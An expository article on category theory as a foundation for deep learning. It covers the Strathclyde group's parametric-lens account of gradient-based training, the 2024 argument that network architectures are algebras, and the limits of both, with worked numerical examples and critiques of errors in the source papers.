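# Category theory as a foundation for deep learning: the Strathclyde group's work, categorical deep learning and Symbolica AI

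## The Strathclyde group and the mathematics its work needs

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies composition, or how one process followed by another makes a third. It arose in algebraic topology in the 1940s and later spread to computer science, where researchers use it to describe programming languages. Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions ("layers") whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Since engineers build networks by composing layers, some mathematicians and computer scientists think category theory is the natural language for describing networks. One sustained attempt to show this began partly at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. It has produced a theory of how networks are trained, published in 2022, and categorical deep learning, a more ambitious 2024 proposal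 for describing how networks of all kinds are built. Symbolica AI, a start-up, has since invested in categorical deep learning.

### The group and the five authors

Strathclyde's Mathematically Structured Programming group is part of the Department of Computer and Information Sciences and dates from 1 July 2008, according to its *People* page. The group's home page states its aim as understanding computation mathematically and using that understanding to create new programming languages. For most of its history, the group did not work on neural networks. A 2013 job notice, preserved in the group's *Older news*, lists the staff's interests as category theory in computer science (Neil Ghani, a co-founder), functional programming and type theory (Conor McBride), and databases and coalgebra, the mathematics of systems that run indefinitely (Clemens Kupke). Functional programming means building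 programs out of mathematical functions, and a type is a label that fixes what kind of data a function accepts or returns. Both subjects deal with when two pieces of program fit together. The group also had a taste for pure mathematics, and a 2011 advertisement sought a researcher who would "appreciate that without beauty, we are lost".

The work moved towards machine learning by way of economics. Classical game theory analyses a game as a whole, whereas *Compositional game theory* (2016) builds large games from small components called open games and derives the equilibria of the large game from those of its parts. Each component chooses a move based on what has already happened and how the rest of the world might respond, so moves travel forwards through the system while prospective payoffs travel backwards. Training a neural network involves a similar two-way flow, and *An Introduction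 to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) notes that the diagrams for open games are related to those for lenses, the two-way maps later used for machine learning. The group held its first Open Games Workshop in July 2017, and Jules Hedges, a specialist in open games, joined in September 2020.

Of the five people who wrote the paper on training, only Ghani and Bruno Gavranović, then Ghani's doctoral student, were at Strathclyde. Gavranović had come from computer science. The *About* page of Gavranović's website describes earlier work in Zagreb reimplementing several neural network designs and writing a tool for computing derivatives automatically. Geoffrey Cruttwell was at Mount Allison University in Canada, and Paul Wilson and Fabio Zanasi were at University College London. These collaborators outside Glasgow brought essential parts of the theory. Cruttwell's slides for the talk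 *A categorical framework for gradient-based learning* (2021) credit Gavranović with the construction for handling weights, a team of seven that included Cruttwell with the abstract treatment of derivatives, and Wilson and Zanasi with earlier work on training Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates).

Gavranović started the doctorate in October 2019. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021), which has five authors, came out as a preprint in March 2021 and appeared the next year at ESOP, the European Symposium on Programming (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2022). Gavranović passed the oral examination on 22 September 2023, and Strathclyde awarded the degree on 7 March 2024. The month before, *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) had set out the case for a second theory, categorical deep learning. It appeared that summer in the proceedings of the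 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. The paper lists Symbolica AI, Google DeepMind and the universities of Edinburgh and Cambridge as affiliations, but not Strathclyde, so "the Strathclyde theory" would be the wrong name for the most ambitious part of this line of work.

The group now lists Ghani, Hedges and Gavranović as alumni, and the papers at the top of its publications page in autumn 2026 are about ordinals, graphs and type theory. But Robert Atkey, who is still at Strathclyde, and Zanasi are among the project leaders in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British government-funded programme to find mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

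### How a network is trained

Suppose the task is to estimate how likely an image is to contain a cat, as in Cruttwell's slides. Write X for the set of images and Y for the numbers from 0 to 1. The ideal function from X to Y exists only in principle, and nobody can search through all functions to find it. Engineers instead fix one function with an extra input, f : P × X → Y, where P is the set of possible weight settings, and search only for a good setting p. They have training data to guide them, which is to say images x for which somebody has already supplied the right answer y. A loss function measures how far the prediction f(p, x) falls from y. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights the other way:

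p′ = p − ε∇J(p)

Here J(p) is the loss at weights p, ∇J(p) is its gradient, and ε is a small number called the learning rate.

A network with two weights shows the arithmetic. The first layer multiplies its input by w, and the second multiplies the result by v. With w = 1, v = 3 and an input of 2, the first layer gives 2 and the second gives 6. If the right answer is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 8. Working backwards, the rate of change of the loss with respect to the prediction is 6 − 10 = −4. Multiplying this rate by the second layer's input gives the rate for v, which is −4 × 2 = −8. Multiplying it by v instead gives the signal passed back to the first layer, which is −4 × 3 = −12. The first layer multiplies that signal by its own input to get the rate for w, which is −12 × 2 = −24. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weights are w = 1.24 and v = 3.08, the prediction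 moves to about 7.64, and the loss drops to about 2.8.

This backward sweep is backpropagation, the chain rule of calculus applied one layer at a time from the end of the network to the start. Each layer needs only its own rule, the values it kept from the forward sweep, and the signal from the layer after it. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* points out that working backwards is far more efficient than working forwards when a function has many inputs and few outputs. This is the case for a neural network, which may have billions of weights but whose loss is a single number.

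The optimiser turns the gradient into new weights. The simplest optimiser uses plain subtraction, as above. An optimiser with momentum also carries over part of the previous change, and Adagrad adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Engineers can swap the optimiser, the loss function, the learning rate or the network without changing the other parts.

### Categories, functors and string diagrams

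A category consists of objects and arrows between them, also called morphisms. Whenever one arrow runs from A to B and another from B to C, they must have a composite arrow from A to C. Every object must have an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. Composition must also be associative, meaning that in a chain of three arrows, it makes no difference whether the first two or the last two are composed first.

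The standard example is the category Set, whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions. The function *length*, from words to whole numbers, counts letters, and the function *parity*, from whole numbers to the set {even, odd}, tells whether a number is even or odd. Their composite, written parity ∘ length, sends "horse" to odd because the word has 5 letters. The identity arrow on the set of words returns each word unchanged.

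Ordinary network training takes place in a more restricted category, whose objects are spaces of lists of real numbers and whose arrows are smooth functions, meaning functions with derivatives of every order. Abstraction is useful because a theorem proved using only certain listed properties holds in every category that has them. In the doctoral thesis *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, Gavranović (2024) compares this to a software interface, where a programmer who relies only on the published interface need not worry about what lies behind it.

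A functor is a translation from one category to another that preserves composition and identities. It sends each object to an object and each arrow to an arrow. Translating a composite gives the same result as composing the translations, so F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). Lists give a functor from Set to itself. It sends the set of words to the set of lists of words, and it sends *length* to the function that measures every word in a list. For the list (cat, bird), measuring each word gives (3, 4), and then taking parities gives (odd, even). Applying the composite function to each word gives the same list.

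The condition fails if the translation also reverses the list each time. In two steps, (cat, bird) becomes (4, 3) and then, after the second reversal, (odd, even). In a single step, the composite reverses the list only once and gives (even, odd). The result depends on how the work is divided, so this translation is not a functor. Such a failure would be serious for a neural network because the gradient would depend on where the programmer drew the line between layers. The chain rule prevents this, and the 2022 theory relies heavily on the fact that a functor can describe backpropagation.

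String diagrams show arrows and their composites, with a wire for each object and a box for each arrow. In the diagram of parity ∘ length, a wire for words enters a box marked *length*, a wire for whole numbers runs from there to a box marked *parity*, and a wire for {even, odd} comes out. Boxes side by side stand for processes running in parallel, and in Set a wire may fork to show that two boxes use the same value. Engineers have long drawn neural networks in roughly this way, but string diagrams have fixed rules, so redrawing a diagram according to those rules proves that two composites are equal. The diagrams also greatly reduce notation. When two-way maps compose, the formula for the backward part is full of nested brackets, while the diagram shows two boxes with their wires joined. In his slides, Cruttwell says the project "convinced me of the usefulness of string diagrams".

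### The problem the authors saw

In March 2021, in a post announcing the preprint, *Towards Categorical Foundations of Learning* (2021), Gavranović called deep learning "notoriously an ad-hoc field". Practitioners had effective methods, but it was still hard to define "neural network" precisely in a way that covered every use of the term. Papers introduced each optimiser with its own update formula and each architecture with its own informal picture. There was no common language for working out whether two methods were variants of one idea or differed in some way that mattered, or for checking that a description was complete. The preprint addressed this by looking for the least structure that learning requires.

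In his thesis, Gavranović puts the complaint more strongly. He compares deep learning to alchemy, which built up practical skill for centuries without knowledge of atoms, and writes that "there is no periodic table of neural network architectures". The comparison combines two separate problems. Deep learning lacks a uniform way to specify networks and training methods, which a mathematical language could plausibly supply. It also lacks explanations for what trained networks do. Gavranović mentions scaling laws (regular improvements as networks and data grow) and double descent, in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the network gets larger. A precise account of how the layers fit together does not by itself predict either one. Chemistry's periodic table gained acceptance partly because chemists used it to predict undiscovered elements, which is much harder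 than classifying known ones.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical derivation can show that a known optimiser or layer is an instance of a general definition, so that whatever holds for the definition holds for it too. It can also extend a method to new settings, as when the 2021 preprint applies the same definitions to ordinary networks and Boolean circuits. It does not establish that anyone will build a better network as a result. *Autodiff through function types* (2026), a CyberCat Institute post on joint work with Gavranović, uses general facts about categories to derive a way to extend backpropagation to programming languages in which functions can take and return other functions. The method was already known, and only the derivation is new. According to the introduction, the idea sounds as if it should revolutionise machine learning, "but then doesn't".

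The 2021 paper presents an implementation in Python. Running code shows whether the definitions are complete enough to execute, which a proof can leave open. If such a program trains a network to the same accuracy as standard software, that is good evidence that the theory describes training correctly, but weak evidence of an advantage. To show an advantage, the program would have to be faster, more accurate, shorter or less prone to error than the tools engineers already use.

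A company's results could in principle supply that missing evidence, since a theory's elegance does not win customers or raise benchmark scores. But those results are hard to interpret. A successful product may owe more to good engineers and plenty of computing power than to the theory behind the company, and a failed one would not disprove the theorems. Investment is weaker evidence still. CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) described Symbolica's March 2024 funding round as based largely on applications of the ideas in the position paper. The round therefore reflects what investors hoped for at a time when there was little to measure.

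Other researchers' judgement is useful mainly on whether the theory lets them do anything they couldn't do already, but it is hard to find people who can judge both the mathematics and the machine learning. Gavranović warns that category theory "cannot easily be picked up in a month". Many machine-learning researchers will therefore form a view without working through the mathematics, while those who have worked through it have usually invested years in the approach. Peer review helps only partly, because reviewers at ESOP assess work on programming languages and a position paper at ICML is meant to argue for an opinion. Admissions from people with a stake in the theory probably deserve extra weight, and the thesis contains one. In it, Gavranović distinguishes fields where category theory has only redescribed structure that practitioners already knew from fields where it has brought them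 something new. He places categorical deep learning on the borderline, as a subject that can describe a great deal but "hasn't quite justified itself with many new insights".

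## The 2022 theory of gradient-based learning and its test in code

Training a network involves weights, information flowing in two directions, and derivatives. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* models each with a separate construction. All three constructions existed before the paper, and its contribution is how it combines them.

### Weights, two-way maps and derivatives

The Para construction handles weights. It turns a category into another with the same objects, in which an arrow from A to B is a parametric map, meaning a weight object P together with an arrow f : P × A → B in the original category. Composing f with g : Q × B → C gives a parametric map with weight object Q × P, which sends (q, p, a) to g(q, f(p, a)). For example, a network that multiplies its input by w and then by v is a single arrow whose weights are pairs (v, w). Para also allows reparametrisation,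 which replaces a map's weights with the output of another map α : Q → P, so that f(p, a) becomes f(α(q), a).

Lenses supply the two directions. A lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) has a forward part f : A → B and a backward part f* : A × B′ → A′. In machine learning, A and B hold values while A′ and B′ hold changes to those values. The backward part takes the original input and a change wanted in the output, and returns a change to the input. Programmers already used lenses to read and update one field inside a larger record. To compose (f, f*) with a second lens (g, g*), one runs the forward parts in order and the backward parts in reverse order:

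forward: a ↦ g(f(a))

backward: (a, c′) ↦ f*(a, g*(f(a), c′))

The forward map f turns up in the backward formula because g* needs to know what input g received.

So far the backward part could be anything of the right type. The reverse derivative picks out a particular one. For every arrow f : A → B it gives an arrow R[f] : A × B → A. For functions on lists of real numbers, R[f](a, v) is v multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of f, the Jacobian being the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. If f multiplies two numbers, so that f(p, a) = p·a, then R[f](p, a, v) = (v·a, v·p), and each factor receives v times the other factor. The chain rule for reverse derivatives is

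R[g ∘ f](a, c′) = R[f](a, R[g](f(a), c′))

The right-hand side is the backward formula for composing lenses, with R[f] and R[g] in place of f* and g*. Composing two functions and then differentiating therefore gives the same result as differentiating each and then composing the lenses. The translation f ↦ (f, R[f]) also preserves identities, so it is a functor, and this is the precise sense in which backpropagation can work layer by layer.

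Applying this functor to a parametric map gives a parametric lens. Its forward part has the form P × A → B. Its backward part has the form P × A × B′ → P′ × A′ and returns corrections to both the weights and the input. The construction works in any category with a reverse derivative, an operation defined by seven axioms. An extended version of the paper, *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024), shows that a training step uses only five of these axioms. The other two concern derivatives of derivatives.

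### One training step by hand

A parametric lens needs three more components before it can be used for training. It takes in a desired change to the output, whereas training data contain correct answers, and it returns a change to the weights rather than the new weights.

The loss is a parametric map from B to an object L (usually the real numbers), with the right answer in the position of the weight. The learning rate is a lens from (L, L′) to (1, 1), where 1 is a set with one element. A one-element set carries no information, so this lens closes the diagram on the right. Its backward part turns the loss into a signal that travels back, which in ordinary training is the constant −ε. The optimiser is a lens from (P, P) to (P, P′) whose forward part copies the weight p into the network and whose backward part returns p + p′. Attaching it to the network is a reparametrisation. When Gavranović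 announced the preprint on the Category Theory Zulip, a discussion forum, he called it "a bit surprising" that optimisers were lenses too.

Suppose the network is f(p, a) = p·a, with weight p = 2, input a = 3 and a correct answer of 10. The loss is quadratic and the learning rate is 0.01. The prediction is 6, so the loss is ½(6 − 10)² = 8. The learning-rate lens sends back −0.01. The loss multiplies that by the error, 6 − 10 = −4, and passes 0.04 to the network. The network's backward part gives R[f](2, 3, 0.04) = (0.12, 0.08). The optimiser adds 0.12 to the weight, which becomes 2.12, and the prediction rises to 6.36.

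Ordinary training discards the other number, 0.08, which is a correction to the input, whereas deep dreaming uses it and discards the 0.12. The optimiser is attached to the input instead of the weight, so the input becomes 3.08 and the weight stays at 2. Repeating this procedure with a trained image classifier alters a photograph of a landscape until the classifier detects a cat in it. Practitioners usually use a different loss and a positive learning rate, which raises the score for "cat" whatever the current prediction is. The theory handles this by replacing those two components. The diagrams do help here, because they show that training and dreaming are the same system with the optimiser on a different wire.

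The same definitions apply to circuits that compute with bits. Addition of bits is XOR (1 if exactly one of two bits is 1), multiplication is AND, and the arrows are polynomials built from these. The loss is the XOR of the prediction and the right answer, and the learning rate passes the loss back unchanged. Let the weight p be 0, the input a be 1 and the right answer be 1. The prediction is 0 AND 1 = 0, so the loss and the signal going back are both 1. The rule for multiplication gives corrections of 1·1 = 1 to the weight and 1·0 = 0 to the input. The new weight is 0 XOR 1 = 1, and the circuit now gives the right answer.

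The theory also covers a whole training run. Each step takes the old weights and a training example and returns new weights, so it is itself a parametric map, with data as its parameters instead of weights. Composing these steps in Para gives the run. A second step on the example above takes the weight from 2.12 to about 2.23.

The theory specifies each update exactly, but its definitions don't guarantee that the loss will fall during a run, and its theorems don't address whether repeated updates are useful. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.01, the weight in the first example jumps from 2 to 14 and the prediction from 6 to 42. With bits, a smaller step isn't possible. For example, a circuit that computes (p XOR q) AND a might start with both weights at 0, an input of 1 and a right answer of 1. The rule flips both weights at once, which leaves the output at 0, and the next step flips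 them back, so the circuit never learns this example.

### Nesterov momentum and three wrong formulas

The benefit of treating an optimiser as a lens is clearest with Nesterov momentum. In plain gradient descent, the optimiser's forward part only copies the weights. Nesterov momentum also stores their last movement, s, and computes the gradient at the point the weights would reach if they kept moving the same way. Its forward part therefore supplies the network with p + γs, where p is the current weights and γ is a number such as 0.9, and its backward part updates both s and p. Programmers usually handle this look-ahead as a special case, but lens composition handles it automatically.

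Continuing the example, p = 2.12 and s = 0.12. With γ = 0.9, the network receives a look-ahead weight of 2.228, predicts 6.684 and returns a correction of about 0.099. The standard rule for the new movement is s′ = γs + p′, which gives about 0.207 and a new weight of about 2.327. The preprint has s′ = −γs + p′, which gives about −0.009. The weight therefore falls to 2.111, although the look-ahead raised it and the correct answer requires 3.33. The 2024 version and Gavranović's thesis have the same minus sign.

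The formula for softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is also wrong. The standard formula is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Both versions of the paper add the network's raw score for that class to this. The result is the same whichever class is correct, so a network trained on the printed loss would ignore the labels. The worked update rule a few pages later has the correct gradient. Both versions also list the two halves of the quadratic loss's reverse derivative in the wrong order, and the thesis corrects this.

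These slips are easy to fix and do not affect the functor or the general definitions. But they matter to the hope that a formal language will make machine learning more rigorous, because a lens with a wrong sign is still a lens and still composes with the others. The formalism ensures that components fit together, but someone still has to check that they are the right ones.

### The condition that the theory removed

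The main predecessor was *Backprop as Functor*, a 2017 paper by Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras. According to Gavranović, it was the first to treat weights, backpropagation, loss and gradient descent together in categorical terms. Its functor built the loss and the descent step into every layer. Each layer therefore sent a complete target value back to the previous layer, whereas a parametric lens sends back only a correction. Turning a gradient into a target value required inverting the derivative of the loss.

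That is possible for the quadratic loss, whose slope gives the size of the error, but not for the L1 loss (the absolute error), whose slope is 1 or −1 however large the error is. Gavranović points out that the condition also excludes the hinge loss, which is common for classifiers. Nobody imposes such a condition in practice. The five authors avoid it by having the functor supply only derivatives and composing the loss on afterwards. They also fix a fault in the earlier paper, which counted certain networks as equal although its functor could send them to unequal results. They prevent this by tracking reparametrisations explicitly, as a second layer of arrows between arrows.

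Removing the condition does not by itself make the theory cover the excluded losses, because the L1 and hinge losses have corners and the category of smooth functions contains no functions with corners. ReLU, a very common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, has the same problem. Cruttwell and colleagues acknowledge this for ReLU and rely on a theorem by Wilson and Zanasi that extends some reverse derivative categories with a step function, which can be used to build ReLU. They leave classifiers that use the hinge loss to future work. The basic theory therefore covers an idealised kind of deep learning, and many everyday networks need the extension.

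The 2024 version widens the range of examples. It treats common layers one by one and adds generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another learns to detect it. The optimiser lowers the loss for one network and raises it for the other. The construction fails for bits, because adding and subtracting a bit are the same operation, so the optimiser could not update the two networks in opposite directions.

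### What the thesis adds

Gavranović's thesis narrows a gap between the mathematics and real software. The formula for composing lenses uses f(a) in both the forward and backward directions, so a program that followed it literally would compute f(a) twice. Ordinary software stores the value during the forward pass, which saves time but uses more memory. Engineers face this trade-off when they train large networks. Lenses cannot distinguish the two programs, because both return the same gradient. The thesis replaces lenses with a more general structure, weighted optics, that records what the forward pass keeps for the backward pass. It also extends the treatment of architectures to recurrent networks, graph networks and transformers, although Gavranović writes that "very little is known" about what transformers are in categorical terms.

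Gavranović also acknowledges the theory's weak points. The network and the loss get their backward parts from the reverse derivative, but the learning rate can't. It is a map into a one-element set, so its derivative is zero. With that as its backward part, it would send back nothing and the weights would never change. The learning rate therefore has to be put in by hand, which he calls "unsatisfactory". He suspects that a proper theory of repeated training steps would solve this problem. The theory also assumes that values can be copied and deleted freely, which rules out probabilistic and quantum systems.

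### The Python library

The paper's code is *Numeric Optics*, a Python library in which each lens is an object with a forward and a backward function. A standard layer is one line, `linear(a, b) >> bias(b) >> activation`, and the library obtains the layer's gradient by composing the three backward functions. Users add an optimiser by writing a new lens.

The authors tested the library against Keras, a mainstream framework. The repository has one script for the library and one for Keras for experiments on each of two datasets: Iris, a small set of flower measurements, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The paper reports that the same MNIST model reached "comparable accuracy" in both. It gives no percentages, number of runs or training times, and the 2024 version repeats the statement without adding these details.

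The authors present this as a demonstration of correctness, and it suggests the library has no gross errors. But accuracy is a weak test, since a network with slightly wrong gradients can often still learn to read digits. Comparing the gradients number by number would have been more convincing.

The paper claims that the library makes gradients simpler to compute and is easier to modify. Both advantages are plausible for someone writing a small library from scratch, but Keras users already get gradients automatically and can already swap optimisers. Neither version of the paper describes a task on which the lens-based library did better. Adoption has been slight. The repository, on Wilson's GitHub account (statusfailed, 2021), had 25 stars in April 2025 and was last changed in May 2022. The same account has a smaller Haskell program, *Experiments for Reverse Derivative Ascent*, for training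 Boolean circuits on the same two data sets.

### An idea that should have changed practice

Differentiating through functions would be a plausible way for the theory to improve training directly. A February 2026 post from CyberCat Institute explains the appeal, crediting the idea to a conversation with Mario Alvarez-Picallo. Suppose a "weight" could be an entire function from A to B, and the network applied this function to its input. Such a network could represent any function from A to B, so nobody would need to design architectures any more.

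This network does have a backward pass. Each time a program applies a function to an input, the backward pass records that input and the error in the output as a pair. The gradient for the function is the list of these pairs. For example, if the program calls the function once, and the function sends 3 to 6 when the right answer is 10, the error is 6 − 10 = −4 and the gradient is the list [(3, −4)].

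Plain gradient descent uses the list to change the function only at the listed inputs. With a rate of 0.01, it changes the function's value at 3 from 6 to 6.04 and leaves its value at 2.9 unchanged. Repeating this memorises the training data without improving the function at other inputs. The sensible alternative is to represent the function by a network with ordinary numerical weights and train that network on the list of pairs. Then, the author writes, "we are back to doing ordinary deep learning with extra steps".

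A network can generalise from 3 to 2.9 because of the restricted family of functions that its architecture can represent and the way training searches that family. A theory of how gradients compose does not determine which family to use. The author still thinks the method could be useful, since it would let programmers build networks with standard functional tools such as mapping and filtering. A fast version would probably need new low-level code.

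## The 2024 argument that architectures are algebras

A theory of training can explain how to compute gradients for any given network architecture, but it gives no reason to prefer one architecture over another. That choice affects how much a network can learn from limited data. In a 2024 position paper, Gavranović and colleagues addressed the question by proposing a single mathematical account of how to build networks.

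### Two ways to describe a network

Some researchers describe a network by the constraints it must satisfy, as in geometric deep learning, which derives network layers from the symmetries of their data. For example, if shifting an image should only shift a layer's response, that requirement fixes the layer's general form. Programmers usually describe a network by its implementation, the operations a computer performs, using libraries such as PyTorch and JAX.

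Both approaches have gaps. A constraint is useful only if researchers can work out which layers satisfy it, and they know how to do that for certain symmetries but not for most other requirements. A program runs, but its general properties are rarely obvious from its code. The paper argues that one theory should cover both constraints and implementations, so that stating the structure leads to the implementation.

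A footnote to the final title, *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, explains that it means a theory of all architectures that is algebraic in character. It does not use "algebraic theory" in the technical mathematical sense, which is a set of operations, each with a fixed number of inputs, together with the equations they obey. The first version had no "All" in its title, and the conference's poster listing, *Position Paper* by Araujo, Dudzik and colleagues, still leaves it out. The older title suits the contents better, since the worked examples are networks that geometric deep learning already explained, plus several kinds of recurrent and tree-shaped network.

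### Symmetry as an algebra

A group is a collection of reversible transformations that includes doing nothing and the result of doing any two in a row. For an image of two pixels, the group might contain only e, which does nothing, and s, which swaps the pixels. Swapping twice does nothing, so ss = e.

A monad is a functor from a category to itself with a rule for wrapping a value and a rule for flattening two layers into one. For a group G, the functor sends a set X to G × X, the set of pairs of a transformation and a value. If s is a swap, the pair (s, x) represents a swap of x that has not been carried out yet. Wrapping turns x into (e, x), where e is the identity. Flattening turns (g, (h, x)) into (gh, x), so two swaps in a row, (s, (s, x)), become (e, x), which leaves x unchanged.

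An algebra for this monad is a set A with a map a : G × A → A that carries the instructions out. It must satisfy two equations:

a(e, x) = x

a(g, a(h, x)) = a(gh, x)

In words, the identity instruction leaves x unchanged, and carrying out two instructions in turn gives the same result as combining them into one and carrying that out. A homomorphism from this algebra to another algebra (B, b) is a map f : A → B with f(a(g, x)) = b(g, f(x)). Transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. This is the definition of equivariance, so the equivariant layers of geometric deep learning are exactly the homomorphisms that are also linear.

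A linear layer on two pixels with weights [[k, l], [m, n]] sends (x, y) to (kx + ly, mx + ny). Swapping the input first gives (ky + lx, my + nx), and swapping the output instead gives (mx + ny, kx + ly). The two results agree for every x and y only if k = n and l = m, which reduces the four weights to two. For example, [[2, 5], [5, 2]] meets this condition, and it sends (1, 3) to (17, 11) and (3, 1) to (11, 17). With [[2, 5], [4, 3]], (1, 3) goes to (17, 13), but (3, 1) goes to (11, 15) instead of (13, 17).

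The same argument, applied to a ring of 1,000 pixels and all its rotations, reduces the number of weights from a million to 1,000. The resulting layer is a convolution, the standard layer for images. Engineers usually also make each output depend only on nearby pixels, which the symmetry does not require. The paper's appendices set up the corresponding constraints for graph networks and networks on spheres.

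An invariant layer gives the same output after the swap. Its matrix must have equal columns, as in [[2, 2], [5, 5]], which sends both (1, 3) and (3, 1) to (8, 20). The paper's version of this example mixes up rows and columns. It derives a matrix with equal rows and concludes that the two output pixels must be the same. But [[2, 5], [2, 5]] sends (1, 3) to (17, 17) and (3, 1) to (11, 11), so it is not invariant. If the image multiplies the matrix from the left instead, the layer is invariant but its outputs are 8 and 20, so the conclusion is wrong under either convention. The error does not affect the general definitions.

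None of this adds a new layer to geometric deep learning. In *Categorical Deep Learning*, the slides for an April 2024 talk, Gavranović calls the translation into algebras "in many ways, a trivial step". The translation's value depends on whether the new definition extends to cases that groups can't handle.

### From symmetries to lists

Many computations are not reversible. A program that finds the shortest route discards the longer ones, and its answer isn't enough to recover them. The definition of an algebra doesn't require reversibility, or even the wrapping and flattening rules. An algebra for a plain functor F is a set S with a map F(S) → S that doesn't have to satisfy any equations.

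For lists of items from a set A, the functor sends S to 1 + A × S, where the plus sign means "either one or the other". An algebra then consists of a starting state in S and a rule, cell(a, s), that combines an item with a state to give a new state. Lists themselves form such an algebra, with the empty list as the start and "put a on the front" as the rule. A homomorphism f from lists to S must satisfy:

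f(empty list) = starting state

f(a followed by rest) = cell(a, f(rest))

Functional programmers call this a fold. Each choice of starting state and cell determines exactly one fold, which has the form of a recurrent neural network, a network that processes a sequence by applying one cell repeatedly.

Suppose the starting state is 0 and cell(a, s) = a + 0.5s. For the list [1, 2, 3], the fold starts with the last element. The 3 gives 3 + 0 = 3, the 2 gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the 1 gives 1 + 1.75 = 2.75. Adding a 4 to the front gives 4 + 1.375 = 5.375 and doesn't require rereading the list. A network that reads from left to right would get 4.25 for [1, 2, 3], the same result as applying the fold to the reversed list.

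The paper describes the two equations as generalised equivariance, since they fix how the output changes when the list grows. How strict they are depends on the state. If the state is a single number equal to the output, a fold cannot compute an average. The lists [3] and [3, 3] both have average 3, but adding a 0 to the front changes the averages to 1.5 and 2. If the state holds a running total and a count, a fold can compute the average. If the state is large enough to hold the whole list, it can compute any function of the list. The equations therefore constrain a network only once the engineer has chosen a state.

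Other functors give other networks. A + S² describes binary trees, where a rule combines the states of two branches, and its parametric algebras are the cells of recursive networks. Reversing the arrow gives coalgebras, which model systems that keep running, such as a Mealy machine, which takes an input and its current state and returns an output and a new state. *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* identifies a recurrent network with an output at every step as a Mealy machine with learnable behaviour. It credits a 2015 blog post by Christopher Olah with first conjecturing the link between such networks and functional programming.

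### Why the weights must match

The matrix calculation works only for linear layers, and recurrent cells are rarely linear. The 2024 paper uses Para, the setting of parametric maps from the 2022 theory, to handle weights explicitly. Reparametrisations in Para form a second level of arrows, called 2-morphisms, so reparametrising f to get g gives a 2-morphism from f to g.

Weight tying, the use of one weight in several places, comes from the copy map, which sends p to (p, p). If each step of the example cell has its own weight in place of the 0.5, folding [1, 2, 3] gives 1 + 2u + 3uv, where u is the weight at the step for the 1 and v is the weight at the step for the 2. The last weight drops out because it multiplies the starting state, 0. Copying one weight w into both places gives 1 + 2w + 3w², which is 2.75 again at w = 0.5. The reverse derivative of copying is addition, so training adds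 up the corrections from all the places where a weight appears. When the weights are all 0.5, the output changes at a rate of 3.5 with respect to u and 1.5 with respect to v, and its rate with respect to w is their sum, 5.

So far the copying has been the engineer's choice, but Theorem G.10 identifies a setting where it is mathematically required. In an algebra for a monad in Para, the map that carries out the instructions has weights in P. Carrying out two instructions in turn uses this map twice and takes a pair of weights from P × P. Flattening them first uses the map once and takes a single weight from P. These two parametric maps can't be equal, because they have different sets of weights. A "lax" algebra requires only a 2-morphism from one to the other, which amounts to a map from P to P × P. The wrapping rule similarly requires a map from P to a one-element set. The theorem states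 that these maps obey the laws of a comonoid, an abstract version of copying and deleting. When the weights are ordinary lists of numbers, true copying and deleting are the only maps that obey those laws.

For instance, suppose the instruction n means "let n years pass", and the algebra multiplies a bank balance by wⁿ, where w is the weight. One year followed by two multiplies the balance by w × w² = w³, the same as three years at once. If the first year uses a weight of 2 and the next two use a weight of 3, the balance is multiplied by 2 × 3² = 18, whereas three years at once would multiply it by 8 or 27, depending on which weight is used. The flattening rule holds for all balances and numbers of years only if every step uses the same weight.

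### What is still conjecture or hope

The paper proves Theorem G.10 but leaves the "relatively tedious" checking of the laws to the reader. The theorem applies to monads, but a recurrent cell is an algebra for a plain functor. That functor has no flattening rule, so the theorem does not force different steps to share a weight. The paper gets from the cell to the unrolled network, which applies the cell once for each item, by using the free monad, built by applying the functor repeatedly. Conjecture G.12 proposes, without proof, that lax algebras for the functor are equivalent to lax algebras for its free monad.

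The main text makes the less cautious claim that the theory can now describe several influential networks "fully (not just their individual layers!)". An appendix works through the recurrent case by hand and confirms that the copy map satisfies the required equation. But the recursive function in that example already passes the same weight to every step, so the calculation shows only that tied weights are consistent with the theory, not that they follow from it. In his thesis, Gavranović is also tentative about the tree-shaped case, describing its weight sharing only "roughly".

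The paper ends with the authors' hopes for later work, one of which is a theory of nonlinearities, the functions such as ReLU that engineers place between linear layers. Geometric deep learning does not explain the choice of these functions. Para allows nonlinear functions, but that doesn't help anyone choose between them. A simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent design with gates that help it retain information, are both algebras for the list functor. They differ inside the cell, which the theory leaves open, and this difference matters a great deal in practice.

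The authors also hypothesise networks that could learn only well-typed functions, which always accept and return the right kinds of data, or even only correct logical arguments. They suggest that controlling the kinds of argument a network can use would lead to "verifiable AI". They do not construct such a network. A guarantee about types would also not ensure correct results, since a sorting program that always returns an empty list is well typed.

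The paper reports no experiments. It covers attention, the central mechanism of transformers and so of today's language models, only through geometric deep learning, as a case of permutation equivariance (reordering the inputs reorders the outputs). Many layers have that property, including one that adds the average of all the inputs to each of them, so the symmetry does not explain why attention works so well. Leaving this unexplained is a large omission for a theory of all architectures. Gavranović's April slides list attention under future work, where he notes that it challenges the practice of building structure into a network by hand.

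### Follow-up research to 2026

*Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) tries to fill this gap by describing attention in a version of Para whose maps are linear in both weights and data. This version suits the linear maps inside an attention layer but excludes the step that sets how much attention each item receives, because that step is nonlinear.

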